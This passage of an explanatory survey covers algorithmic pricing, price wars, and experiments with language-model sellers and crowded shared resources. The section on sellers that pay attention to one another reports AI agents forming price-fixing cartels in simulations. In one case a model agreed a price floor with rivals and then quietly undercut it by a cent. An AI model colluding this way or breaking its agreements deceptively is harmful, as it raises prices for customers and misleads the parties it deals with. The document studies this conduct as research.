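Even so, the five best-responding sellers earned 0.0337 each, more than the 0.0129 earned by sellers that followed the game's Nash equilibrium and chose low prices at random. Sellers that ignored their rivals completely earned the most, 0.0387. Their software kept moving the price in one direction until profit fell, then reversed. The table shows why sellers would not keep ignoring their rivals.

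| Rule used by the other four sellers | Fifth seller's profit if it best-responds | Fifth seller's profit if it ignores rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to current prices | 0.0337 | 0.0136 |
| Ignore rivals | 0.0690 | 0.0387 |

The fifth seller does better by responding to rivals' prices, whichever kind of opponent it faces. If all five choose their software this way, each ends up with 0.0337 instead of 0.0387, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

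### Sellers that anticipate the reply

In *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998), Tesauro and Kephart found that even the smallest amount of lookahead, in which a seller predicts how its rival will respond, could greatly reduce or eliminate price wars.

Later work used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action will earn, including future profits. Kephart and colleagues describe a version with two sellers. In a cartel, each would earn 0.125, while two best-responders earned 0.0892 each. When one of the two used Q-learning instead, it undercut its rival as usual until the rival's price fell below 0.196. It then dropped its own price straight to 0.037, so low that the rival earned more by jumping back to 0.5. This skipped the least profitable part of the price war and raised the learner's profit to 0.1089 and its rival's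 to 0.1076.

When both sellers learned, prices never fell below 0.44. The sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97% of what a cartel would make. *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002) found that foresight reduced or ended price wars in three market models. However, no theorem guarantees that two sellers who learn at the same time will converge. These results are for two sellers. With three or more, the table of prices and replies that each program had to learn became too large.

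The price war happened because the sellers did not model each other, but it kept prices low for much of the time. Sellers that anticipated each other's responses avoided the price war, but they charged buyers nearly as much as a monopolist would.

### A demand curve with only one price in it

Pricing software often fits a demand curve to past sales and charges the price that the curve shows to be most profitable. If the curve includes only the seller's own price, the software treats any change in sales caused by competitors as random.

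Suppose that two sellers have no costs, and that each one's weekly sales are

$$q_i = 120 - 2p_i + p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 40 dollars, sell 80 units and take in 3,200. A cartel would charge 60, sell 60 units each and take in 3,600 each.

Each seller tries prices of $30 and $50 and fits a straight line to its sales. In one case, the rival also switches between $30 and $50, but at unrelated times, so its price averages $40 whichever price the seller charges. In the other case, both sellers happen to switch in the same weeks.

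| | Rival switches at unrelated times | Rival switches at the same times |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales at 30 dollars | 100 | 90 |
| Average sales at 50 dollars | 60 | 70 |
| Fitted demand | $160 - 2p$ | $120 - p$ |
| Most profitable price on that curve | 40 | 60 |

When two sellers' prices rise together, each seller loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. Software that ignores the rival's price therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to the seller's own price, and recommends a higher one. If the rival's price rises by $\rho$ dollars on average when the seller's own rises by one dollar, the fitted slope is $2-\rho$ instead of 2, and the sellers settle at a price of $120/(3-\rho)$. That price is 40 dollars if the two prices are unrelated, 60 if they are identical, and below 40 if they tend to move in opposite directions.

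Some specialists in revenue management, the field that sets prices for airline seats and hotel rooms, had conjectured that one-price models allow for competition anyway, because the sales data come from a competitive market. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this with two sellers that repeatedly update their demand curves and prices. The conjecture is right if the sellers in the example already know the slope of 2 and estimate only the overall level of demand, in which case they end up at 40 dollars. If they know the level, 120, and estimate only the slope, they end up at the cartel price of 60 dollars. If they estimate both, prices can settle at many different points, depending on where they started.

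### How separate experiments come to coincide

It may seem unlikely that competitors would change their prices at the same times without an agreement. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that it can happen when two sellers use the same kind of software. They studied a standard method for running experiments, known as UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each possible price $k$ a score,

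$$\bar\pi_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

and charges the price with the highest one. Here $\bar\pi_k$ is the average profit at that price so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the seller has tried it, and $t$ is the current period. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried. A monopolist that uses this method will eventually find its best price.

Suppose the two sellers in the example can charge only 40 or 60 dollars, and demand has no random component. Each tries both prices once. If they begin with different prices and then swap, each records 4,000 dollars at the price of 40 and 2,400 at 60. Their records are now identical, and the method has no random element, so they make the same choice in every later period. Each then earns 3,200 dollars when both charge 40 and 3,600 when both charge 60. The software comes to choose 60 more often, although 40 would earn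 more whichever price the rival charged. Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

Randomness in demand breaks this lockstep by making the sellers' records differ and leading them to experiment at different times. In simulations with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80, the median price after two million periods was between 0.45 and 0.48 at the three highest levels of demand noise. As the noise fell, the median rose to 0.64 and then to 0.75. The sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of runs in the least noisy markets, compared with 3% in the noisiest.

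When the researchers replaced UCB with software that chose its experiments at random, the median stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. This software ignored the rival's price too, so the omission alone cannot account for the high prices. It also took two programs that reasoned alike from similar records. (Hansen and colleagues write that the sellers overestimate price sensitivity. The algebra in their online appendix shows that demand looks less sensitive to price than it is.)

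But random experiments do not always prevent this. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers that begin with a period of independent random prices and then always charge the price their fitted curve recommends. Suppose both sellers in the example start at around 30 dollars. Their first estimates of the slope are correct, and each finds that its best price is 37.50. When both raise their prices, each seller's sales fall from 90 to 82.5 units, half the drop it expected. Each concludes that customers are less sensitive to price than it had thought and raises its price again. As these joint increases come to make up most of the data, the price approaches 60.

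Sellers that start at 50 dollars first cut their prices together, because the best response to 50 is 42.50. The joint cuts also make demand look less sensitive to price, and once $\rho$ reaches 0.6, 50 appears to be the best price. Baek and colleagues proved that sellers with a common starting price between the competitive and monopoly levels keep that price, while those that start below or above this range end up at the monopoly price. The proof covers the limiting case of very small initial experiments and a very long run. Larger experiments pull prices back towards the competitive level.

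The sellers don't need identical starting prices. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible combinations of starting prices guarantee prices above the competitive level. But the result seems to depend on the sellers no longer experimenting. Baek and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which sellers keep making independent random changes to their prices and reach the Nash equilibrium. This suggests a fairly simple safeguard: each seller can keep varying its price at random, independently of the others.

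### A false model that fits its own data

In the example, each seller uses the wrong demand curve and never discovers the mistake. The curve $120 - p$ predicts sales of 60 units at a price of 60 dollars, and each seller does sell 60. The curve also predicts that a cut to 45 dollars would raise sales only to 75 units and reduce revenue to 3,375 dollars. If the rival stayed at 60 dollars, the seller would actually sell 90 units and take in 4,050 dollars, but it never finds this out because it never charges 45 while its rival charges 60.

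The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave this kind of situation a general definition in 2016, and called it a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Every player has a set of possible models, which may all be false. In equilibrium, each player's action is the best one according to its model, and its model is the one in the set that best fits the outcomes generated by everybody's actions. In symbols, player $i$ believes in a model $\theta_i$ that satisfies

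$$\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{a_i} \sigma_i(a_i)\, D\big(Q_\sigma(\cdot \mid a_i)\,\big\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a_i)\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i(a_i)$ is how often the player takes action $a_i$, $Q_\sigma$ gives the true probability of each outcome given how the others behave, and $Q_\theta$ gives the model's probability. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Because $\sigma_i$ weights the sum, errors about actions that the player never takes add nothing to it.

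The definition helps explain why Cooper and colleagues found so many prices at which the sellers could settle. If both sellers always charge 50 dollars, each sells 70 units, and many demand lines fit that one data point. One is $140 - 1.4p$, which makes 50 dollars the most profitable price. A similar line exists for every price between 0 and 120 dollars, so any of these prices can persist if the sellers never vary them. If each seller keeps varying its price slightly and independently, only a line that falls by 2 units per dollar fits the data, and 40 dollars is the only price that can persist.

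At 40 dollars the model is still false, since it leaves out the rival's price, but it does no harm. The same exception applied to the resellers whose records already included their rivals' usual reaction. A false model becomes harmful when the rivals' behaviour changes along with the seller's own.

### What is known about software in use

As of 2026, the evidence that one-price models raise prices in real markets comes mostly from theory and simulation. The models seem to be widely used. Baek and colleagues describe fitting demand to a firm's own price history as a common business practice, and Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of the best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

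Hansen and colleagues also looked for the effect in Amazon data from 2014 and 2015, which covered the two leading sellers of each of 830 products. In most cases the two sellers' prices were either nearly unrelated or moved almost perfectly together. Where demand was steadiest, their prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to those of other sellers. This fits the theory, which predicts that sellers' price experiments coincide when demand is steady. But the researchers estimated demand from the number of new product reviews, and they had no data on the sellers' costs or software. They accept that their data cannot rule out other causes, such as a shared supplier, which would also make two sellers change their prices together.

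Baek and colleagues simulated the rental market in central Boston, using 801 representative apartments and a demand model that earlier researchers had estimated for such markets. Each apartment's software considered only its own rent and occupancy. For most starting points, rents ended up above the competitive level, and they began rising within five rounds of price-setting. A monopolist would have charged about 25% more than the competitive rent. These results show that the effect persists in a complicated market. The simulation does not show that Boston's rents are too high, because it assumes the actual rents were competitive. It also treats every apartment as a separate firm.

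The best-known studies of real pricing software examine high prices in general rather than software that ignores competitors. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose when two neighbouring German petrol stations both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer who used the software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. In the American rental market, the government's complaint against the software company RealPage alleged that landlords' software used confidential data from their competitors, which is close to the opposite of ignoring them.

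### Why high prices do not identify the cause

Suppose both sellers in the example charge 60 dollars and sell 60 units each. An investigator who sees only these prices and sales cannot tell which of three explanations is correct. The sellers may have agreed on this price. They may instead be using one-price models and have drifted to it without either taking the other into account. Or each unit may cost 30 dollars to supply, which would make 60 dollars the Nash equilibrium price.

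Software can also learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning programs that could see each other's prices, and the programs learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival that cut its own. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) questioned the usual assumption that high prices require either threats of punishment or mistakes. In their model, one seller commits to a learning program that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed price, the other optimises against it, and prices end up above the competitive level.

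A seller's response to a rival's price cut is an unreliable test for collusion, because software that ignores competitors can appear to retaliate, as colluding sellers would be expected to do. If one seller in the example cuts its price from 60 to 45 dollars, the other's sales fall from 60 to 45 units. A program that has never recorded the rival's price will estimate that demand has weakened. If it keeps its estimate of the demand curve's slope, it will cut its own price to 52.50 dollars.

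If an investigator knows the costs and the true demand, missed profits are a better clue that a seller's software ignores its rival. In the least noisy markets that Hansen and colleagues simulated, sellers earned only 81% of what they could have made by responding optimally to their rival's actual prices. But a seller that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation also passes up an immediate gain, so the investigator still has to find out what the seller expected its rival to do.

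A more direct test is to correct the seller's belief about demand by having it vary its price at random for a while, independently of its rival. If the rival charges 60 dollars, the data will show that the seller's demand is $180 - 2p$, and one-price software will then cut the price to 45 dollars. A seller that colludes already knows that a cut would raise its profit in the short run, so the new data give it no reason to change its price.

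The test would fail with a firm that knows its software ignores competitors and prefers it that way, because the firm would not want to run the experiment. Hansen and colleagues point out that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified", and in the example each seller takes in 400 dollars a week more than in the Nash equilibrium. Investigators would then need the program's inputs, along with the firm's internal documents or, if the seller is a language model, its written reasoning.

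## Markets run by language-model sellers

Unlike one-price software, a language-model agent that runs a shop can see what other shops charge and reason about what they will charge tomorrow. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested whether such agents can keep a market going. In a simulation called The Crash, five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each day, every firm sees the previous day's prices at a random sample of its competitors, sets its own price and decides how much stock to buy. About 30 customers then each look at a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest.

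A firm's profit on day $t$ is

$$r_t = P_t\,Q_t^{\text{sold}} - c\,Q_t^{\text{buy}} - f - \tau\,C_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is the firm's price, $Q_t^{\text{sold}}$ and $Q_t^{\text{buy}}$ are the units it sells and buys, $c$ is the unit cost (1 dollar), $f$ is the daily overhead (2 dollars), and $\tau$ is a 5% tax on its cash, $C_t$. Each firm starts with 500 dollars and leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero.

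Under these terms, a firm that sells at cost loses 27 dollars on the first day and goes bankrupt after about 51 days. If customers buy one unit each and spread evenly, a firm sells 6 units a day and has to charge at least 1.33 dollars to cover its overhead. The tax takes little from poor firms, but it stops successful ones from building up reserves. A firm that charges 1.94 dollars and sells 6 units a day eventually has about 73 dollars in cash, however much it started with.

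### From price cuts to bankruptcy

Suppose all five firms charge 2 dollars and each customer compares three of them. Each firm makes 6 dollars a day before overhead and tax. If one firm cuts its price to 1.90, it wins every customer who looks at it, which is 60% of all customers, so it sells 18 units and makes 16.20 dollars. The cut is a good response to yesterday's prices, but once the other four firms match it, each firm makes only 5.40. The incentive to undercut remains as prices fall. At a common price of 1.20 dollars, no firm covers its overhead, yet a firm that cuts to 1.15 more than doubles what it makes before overhead and tax.

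Earlier pricing programs also got into price wars of this kind, but they jumped back to a high price once undercutting stopped being profitable. In The Crash, many firms went bankrupt before the survivors raised their prices. Karten and colleagues ran each version of the market three times, with a different random seed each time. The table shows the baseline, in which customers compare three firms and no firm has special instructions.

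| Model running all five firms | Bankruptcy rate | Firms bankrupt, all three runs | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 of 15 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 of 15 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 | 1.94 |

Only two Gemini firms survived across the three runs, so at least one run ended with no sellers. Three runs are too few to rank Gemini against GPT, because one unusual run could reverse their order. Sonnet's difference from both is harder to attribute to chance, since all its firms survived.

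Firms charged less than 1 dollar, although undercutting alone should stop there because every sale below that price loses money. A firm in trouble may have been selling off stock it had already paid for or trying to outlast the others. A sole survivor that charges 30 customers 3.42 dollars each makes more than 70 dollars a day before overhead and tax, while one of five firms charging 1.94 dollars makes less than 6. We can't tell from the bankruptcy rates whether firms priced below cost because they hadn't considered how their competitors would react or because they predicted that their competitors would go bankrupt first.

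The Sonnet firms' pricing is just as hard to interpret. They may have foreseen a price war and avoided it, or each may simply have set its price at twice its cost. Because all five used the same model, they were likely to choose similar prices, and customers then spread fairly evenly among them. This similarity may have protected the firms, even though similar decisions ruined the ten resellers.

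### Customers who compare more firms

In The Crash, collapse became more likely when shoppers compared more prices, even though comparing prices usually gets them a better deal. The way customers divide among five firms with different prices shows why, assuming the cheaper firms have stock.

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
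| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row comes from counting the ten ways to pick three firms out of five. The cheapest firm is in six of these groups. The second-cheapest has the lowest price in three of the other four, and the third-cheapest has the lowest price in the remaining one.

A price cut wins no customers when each customer looks at only one firm, but when customers look at all five, a firm that charges a cent more than the cheapest sells nothing. Karten and colleagues say the collapses happen because greater visibility makes firms undercut one another more aggressively. That is probably part of the explanation, but the bottom row of the table suggests that firms can fail even if none of them sells below cost. If the same firm stays slightly cheaper than the rest, the other four run out of money waiting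 for customers.

Even if all five firms in that market correctly forecast one another's prices, they wouldn't all survive. Each would know that it had to match or beat the lowest price, and the price would fall until a fifth of the customers no longer covered a firm's overhead. Much of the problem is therefore a conflict of interests. With three comparisons, the case for blaming poor prediction is stronger, since the Sonnet firms showed that five sellers can survive there.

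### An instruction to hold the price

Karten and colleagues assigned some firms the role of "Stabilizing Firm". They forbade these firms to sell below cost, including overhead, and advised them to buy only as much stock as they expected to sell. If competitors cut their prices, the firms were to hold theirs ("DO NOT FOLLOW THEM DOWN"). A firm can follow this rule without predicting what its rivals will do. These firms also reviewed their best-performing days, so the instructions may not be the only cause of the results that followed.

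When customers looked at only one firm, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to lower bankruptcy rates to between 0.13 and 0.20. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's rate stayed above 0.80 with three stabilizing firms and fell to 0.07 only when all five were stabilizing. GPT's rate was also above 0.80 with three, higher than its 0.67 with none. When customers compared all five firms, the rate was above 0.65 for every model, even when all five firms were stabilizing.

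Mixed markets can fail because the other firms undercut the stabilizing ones. Suppose each customer compares three of the five firms in a market, and three stabilizing firms hold their price at 2 dollars while the other two charge less. The two cheaper firms win 90% of the customers, which leaves three customers a day for the stabilizing firms. Each stabilizing firm then makes 1 dollar a day from sales and pays 2 dollars in overhead. The stabilizing instruction protects a firm only if nearly all of its competitors follow it too.

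Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring choices more likely. Firms using the trained model competed against firms using an untrained copy. Market survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. The survival rate of firms without the stabilizing role also rose, from zero to 68%.

But these markets lasted only 32 days. With the same starting cash, overhead and tax as in the longer simulation, a firm that bought and sold nothing would still have about 65 dollars at the end. The untrained firms must therefore have lost money by selling too cheaply or buying too much stock. Training reduced those losses, but the markets were too short to show that the trained firms would last a year.

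The trained model also had the highest Economic Alignment Score of the 20 models in the paper, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. The score combines stability, profit and welfare with results from a separate experiment on fraudulent sellers. Its welfare component measures market survival rather than what customers pay, so a successful price-fixing cartel would score well on that component.

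### Other markets, other failures

In *Agent Bazaar*, any firm can buy as much stock as it can afford, but in *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) stock is scarce. Twenty different models ran competing retailers, which first bid for goods and then set prices and wrote advertising slogans. The slogans influenced which retailers a customer noticed, and the customer bought from the cheapest of those. Every retailer saw the same list of goods. Together they began with 450,000 to spend on stock with a total minimum price of 300,000, so they had plenty of money to outbid one another.

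Averaged across ten runs, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 over six rounds. Profit margins shrank, and the share of retailers still active fell to about 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, while half the models made less than 1,500.

Profits depended heavily on getting stock and hardly at all on how well the slogans suited the customers. Bidding well requires guessing what rivals will offer, because winners pay their own bids and want to win by as little as possible. But one model earned nothing because it never placed a valid bid, so the unequal profits reflect basic errors as well as poor forecasting of rivals' bids. The retailers did pay attention to one another's slogans, which soon became very similar. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to imitation rather than to any analysis of what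 customers wanted.

A market can also fail because everyone waits for somebody else to give way. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) studied a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers knew the worst price they could accept. In equilibrium, six pairs trade at $2 and share a total gain of $7.50. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people get close to this within a few rounds. Struski and colleagues ran a five-round market ten times with each model.

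| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Spread of prices around 2 dollars, round 5 | Share of possible gain, worst and best rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |

In their worst round, GPT-5.4's agents realised only about $2.70 of the possible $7.50. They mostly improved on the best current offer by one cent and waited for the gap between bids and asking prices to close. Closing a $2 gap takes 200 such steps, and a round had only 300 turns. Gemini's agents typically accepted a deal when the gap was still around 50 cents, so they traded more often.

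The traders responded closely to one another, adjusting each offer to the last one. But they seem not to have accounted for the others also moving a cent at a time, or for a slightly worse price now often being better than no trade. Their interests also conflict, because each cent a buyer saves comes out of a seller's profit. The smaller GPT model did best, although the experiment was not designed to test the effect of size.

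Sellers in one simulated town hardly changed their prices, even when demand was much higher. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) modelled a lakeside district in Nepal with 100 agents, who had jobs, money and in some cases a business. It compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals. With more tourists, total business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each took in about three times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be chance. Whether tourists were few or many, agents changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on the town's menus.

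A restaurant owner who ignores both customers and competitors won't start a price war or respond to a shortage. Businesses kept the extra money, and wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. There is little basis for blaming this on poor theory of mind. Agents changed a price about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 actions, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation itself makes menus slow to change. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this. If a reminder made wages follow demand again, the agents' main fault would have been failing to consider their own options.

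### Sellers that pay attention to one another

The firms in The Crash could not send messages. In other experiments sellers could, and many used messages to fix prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

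That agent predicted the same problem that ruined the Gemini firms and used that prediction to keep prices up. When Anthropic removed all direct communication between the sellers, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, since sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price.

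Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, lets models run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. According to Claude World, it recruited all three of its competitors and got them to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than its predecessors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

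In the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and then charged $2.14 after the others agreed. If customers always choose the cheapest machine and each seller would otherwise have sold 100 bottles, the one-cent cut raises Sol's profit from $65 to $192.

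Sol had little need to forecast its competitors' prices, because it had just agreed with them on a minimum. Sellers often broke such agreements. Vending Times (2026) counts 11 violations by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Customers gained little when Sol broke the agreement, because they still paid $2.14 for a drink that cost Sol $1.50.

Unlike high prices alone, explicit agreements show that sellers were thinking about one another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers would punish a competitor for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. A rival that only maximises current profit also lowers its price somewhat in response, so only a larger cut counts as punishment.

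Among the untrained models that Tran and Yu tested in pricing games, only GPT-5.2 matched a competitor's price cut. After a 10% cut, it lowered its price by 1.01 dollars for every dollar of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises current profit, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models charged high prices out of habit. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference to a seller who reasons about the market, six of seven sets of prices moved relative to the competitive level.

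A seller that charges twice its cost, as the Sonnet firms nearly did, may be watching its competitors closely or ignoring them. Tran and Yu showed this even more clearly by training a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either an opponent that always copied its last price or one that kept undercutting it. When the trained models later played against their own copies, both versions could settle at about twice their cost and earn around 1.5 times the competitive profit. After a forced 10% price cut, sellers trained against the copier didn't react, while those trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full. Only the second version could sustain a cartel, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

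Investigators often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, which assumes that honest sellers would reach that level. In a double auction run by Struski and colleagues, agents often failed to reach it, so high prices alone may not indicate collusion. Models' written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to their behavior. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

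When sellers do pay attention to one another, instructions can change how they respond. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were higher when the agents were patient than when they cared mainly about immediate profit, and that explicit instructions not to collude lowered prices. In a market with a larger and a smaller model, the larger one set its price just below its competitor's, partly to avoid a price war. The paper describes the two models as a leader and a follower that together kept prices high.

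Whether such restraint counts as success depends on whose interests the experiment measures. The price floor Sol proposed was 1.43 times what the sellers paid for a drink. Karten and colleagues present the stable markets in *Agent Bazaar* as the healthy outcome, and customers in those markets paid 1.45 to 2.69 times the unit cost. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two markets have different expenses. But a rule that stops firms from undercutting one another looks much the same to a customer whether the firms adopted it to prevent bankruptcy or to raise their profits.

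## Agents that crowd a resource of limited capacity

Sellers can watch one another's prices, but users of many shared resources have to decide whether to use them before they know how many others will. A bar, a job queue or a power cable works well up to some limit and badly beyond it. An overload is a round in which more agents use the resource than its capacity allows.

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, gave the standard example, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more. They know only how many came in past weeks.

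If everyone at El Farol shares the same attendance forecast, it will be wrong. If all 100 people expect 35 to attend, they all go, and if they all expect 75, nobody does. In the cobweb market, a price forecast of 50 stayed correct after every farmer had acted on it. No attendance forecast can do this at El Farol, because a farmer can breed a few pigs more or fewer, whereas a drinker has to go or stay home. However, a shared belief about probabilities can remain correct. If everyone thinks that each of the others will go with a probability of about 0.6, going and staying home look about equally good, and people who are indifferent between them can end up going about 60% of the time.

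Arthur simulated people who forecast attendance with simple rules instead of reasoning their way to this belief. Each person received a random handful of rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the same as five weeks ago". If attendance over the past five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the first rule predicts 35 and the second predicts 76, so a person using the first goes and a person using the second stays at home. Every week, people used whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far.

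Average attendance settled at 60, although weekly attendance kept swinging above and below that. If most of the rules in use predict a crowd for a while, few people come. Rules that predict a quiet evening then start to look accurate, people switch to them, and attendance rises. The simulated people don't think about one another. They use only the record of past attendance, which already reflects the others' habits, and this works because their rules differ. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all find the same rule most accurate, and the bar would be either full or empty.

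### Why variety reduces the swings

Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what is now called the minority game. An odd number of players, 1,001 in most of their simulations, each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. At most 500 players can win. If one player picks A and 1,000 pick B, only one player wins, so large swings in the number choosing each side leave winning places unused.

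The players see only which side won in each of the last $M$ rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record of those rounds. With $M = 3$ there are eight possible records and therefore $2^8 = 256$ strategies. Each player is given a few strategies at random and follows the one that would have scored best so far.

When memory is short, there are few distinct strategies, so many players hold the same ones. When one of these strategies has been winning, all its holders use it at once, crowd onto the same side and lose. With more variety, some players use strategies that give opposite answers, so their choices cancel out. Attendance can then vary less than if everyone chose at random, even though the players don't communicate. For example, if 300 of 1,001 players use one strategy and another 300 use its exact opposite, those 600 always split evenly, and only the other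 401 can make attendance vary. If the 401 choose at random, attendance has a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 16 if all 1,001 choose at random.

*How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* gives a more exact condition, reporting that players beat random choice when $2^{M+1}$ is roughly equal to the number of players times the number of strategies each holds. For 1,001 players with five strategies each, this means a memory of about 11 rounds. The swings Challet and Zhang found did shrink as they raised the memory from 6 to 8 to 10. They described players with longer memories as more intelligent, but a longer memory also makes the players less alike, and the two effects are hard to separate when everybody's memory grows together.

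In another simulation, players with different memories competed, and those who remembered more rounds won more often, up to a memory of about six rounds. Challet and Zhang also ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best, until all the players were clones. Every clone had the same proven strategies, but the result was "tremendous waste". When the copying sometimes introduced a new strategy, the swings shrank.

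### Correlated decisions

The harm from similar choices can be calculated. Suppose $N$ agents each request a resource with probability $p$, and any two agents' decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The total number of requests, $A$, then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

Average attendance, $Np$, does not depend on $\rho$, the correlation between people's decisions. If 100 people each go to a bar with a probability of 0.55, average attendance is 55. With independent decisions, the standard deviation is 5, and more than 60 people come on about 13% of evenings. If each person's probability stays at 0.55, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation to 16. More than 60 people then come on about 37% of evenings, assuming attendance still follows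 a roughly bell-shaped curve.

An experiment with recent language models comes close to isolating this effect. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to participate. A group did best if a third of its members participated, and its loss was $(f - 1/3)^2$, where $f$ was the share that participated. All four agents had the same goal, so conflicting interests played no part.

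Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of random digits and letters irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they read it as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. For one agent, this is a reasonable way to make a random choice. When every agent had its own identifier, the groups' average loss was between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the 0.056 expected if agents chose independently at random.

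Then the researchers gave all four agents the same identifier. Agents took part about as often as before, but all four now made the same choice in 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups. Losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19 respectively, more than the 0.111 that would have resulted if no agent had ever taken part. These losses were 3.5 to 3.8 times those expected from independent choices, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 in the formula.

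When the prompts were identical but contained no identifier, 39% of the Sol groups were unanimous, slightly more than the 33% expected by chance. So copies of one model can choose differently on the same question. The copies that shared an identifier made the same choice because they all used it in the same way. No agent could have foreseen this by reasoning about its partners, because it was not told that they had the same identifier.

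### Language models at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) also attribute overloads in their version of the El Farol problem mainly to correlated decisions. They ran 43 games, each with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. In every round, each agent chose whether to request a unit. Agents that requested one won a point if total requests were within capacity and lost a point if there was an overload. The scoring was reversed for agents that held back. The agents knew the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance, and were told to maximise their own points.

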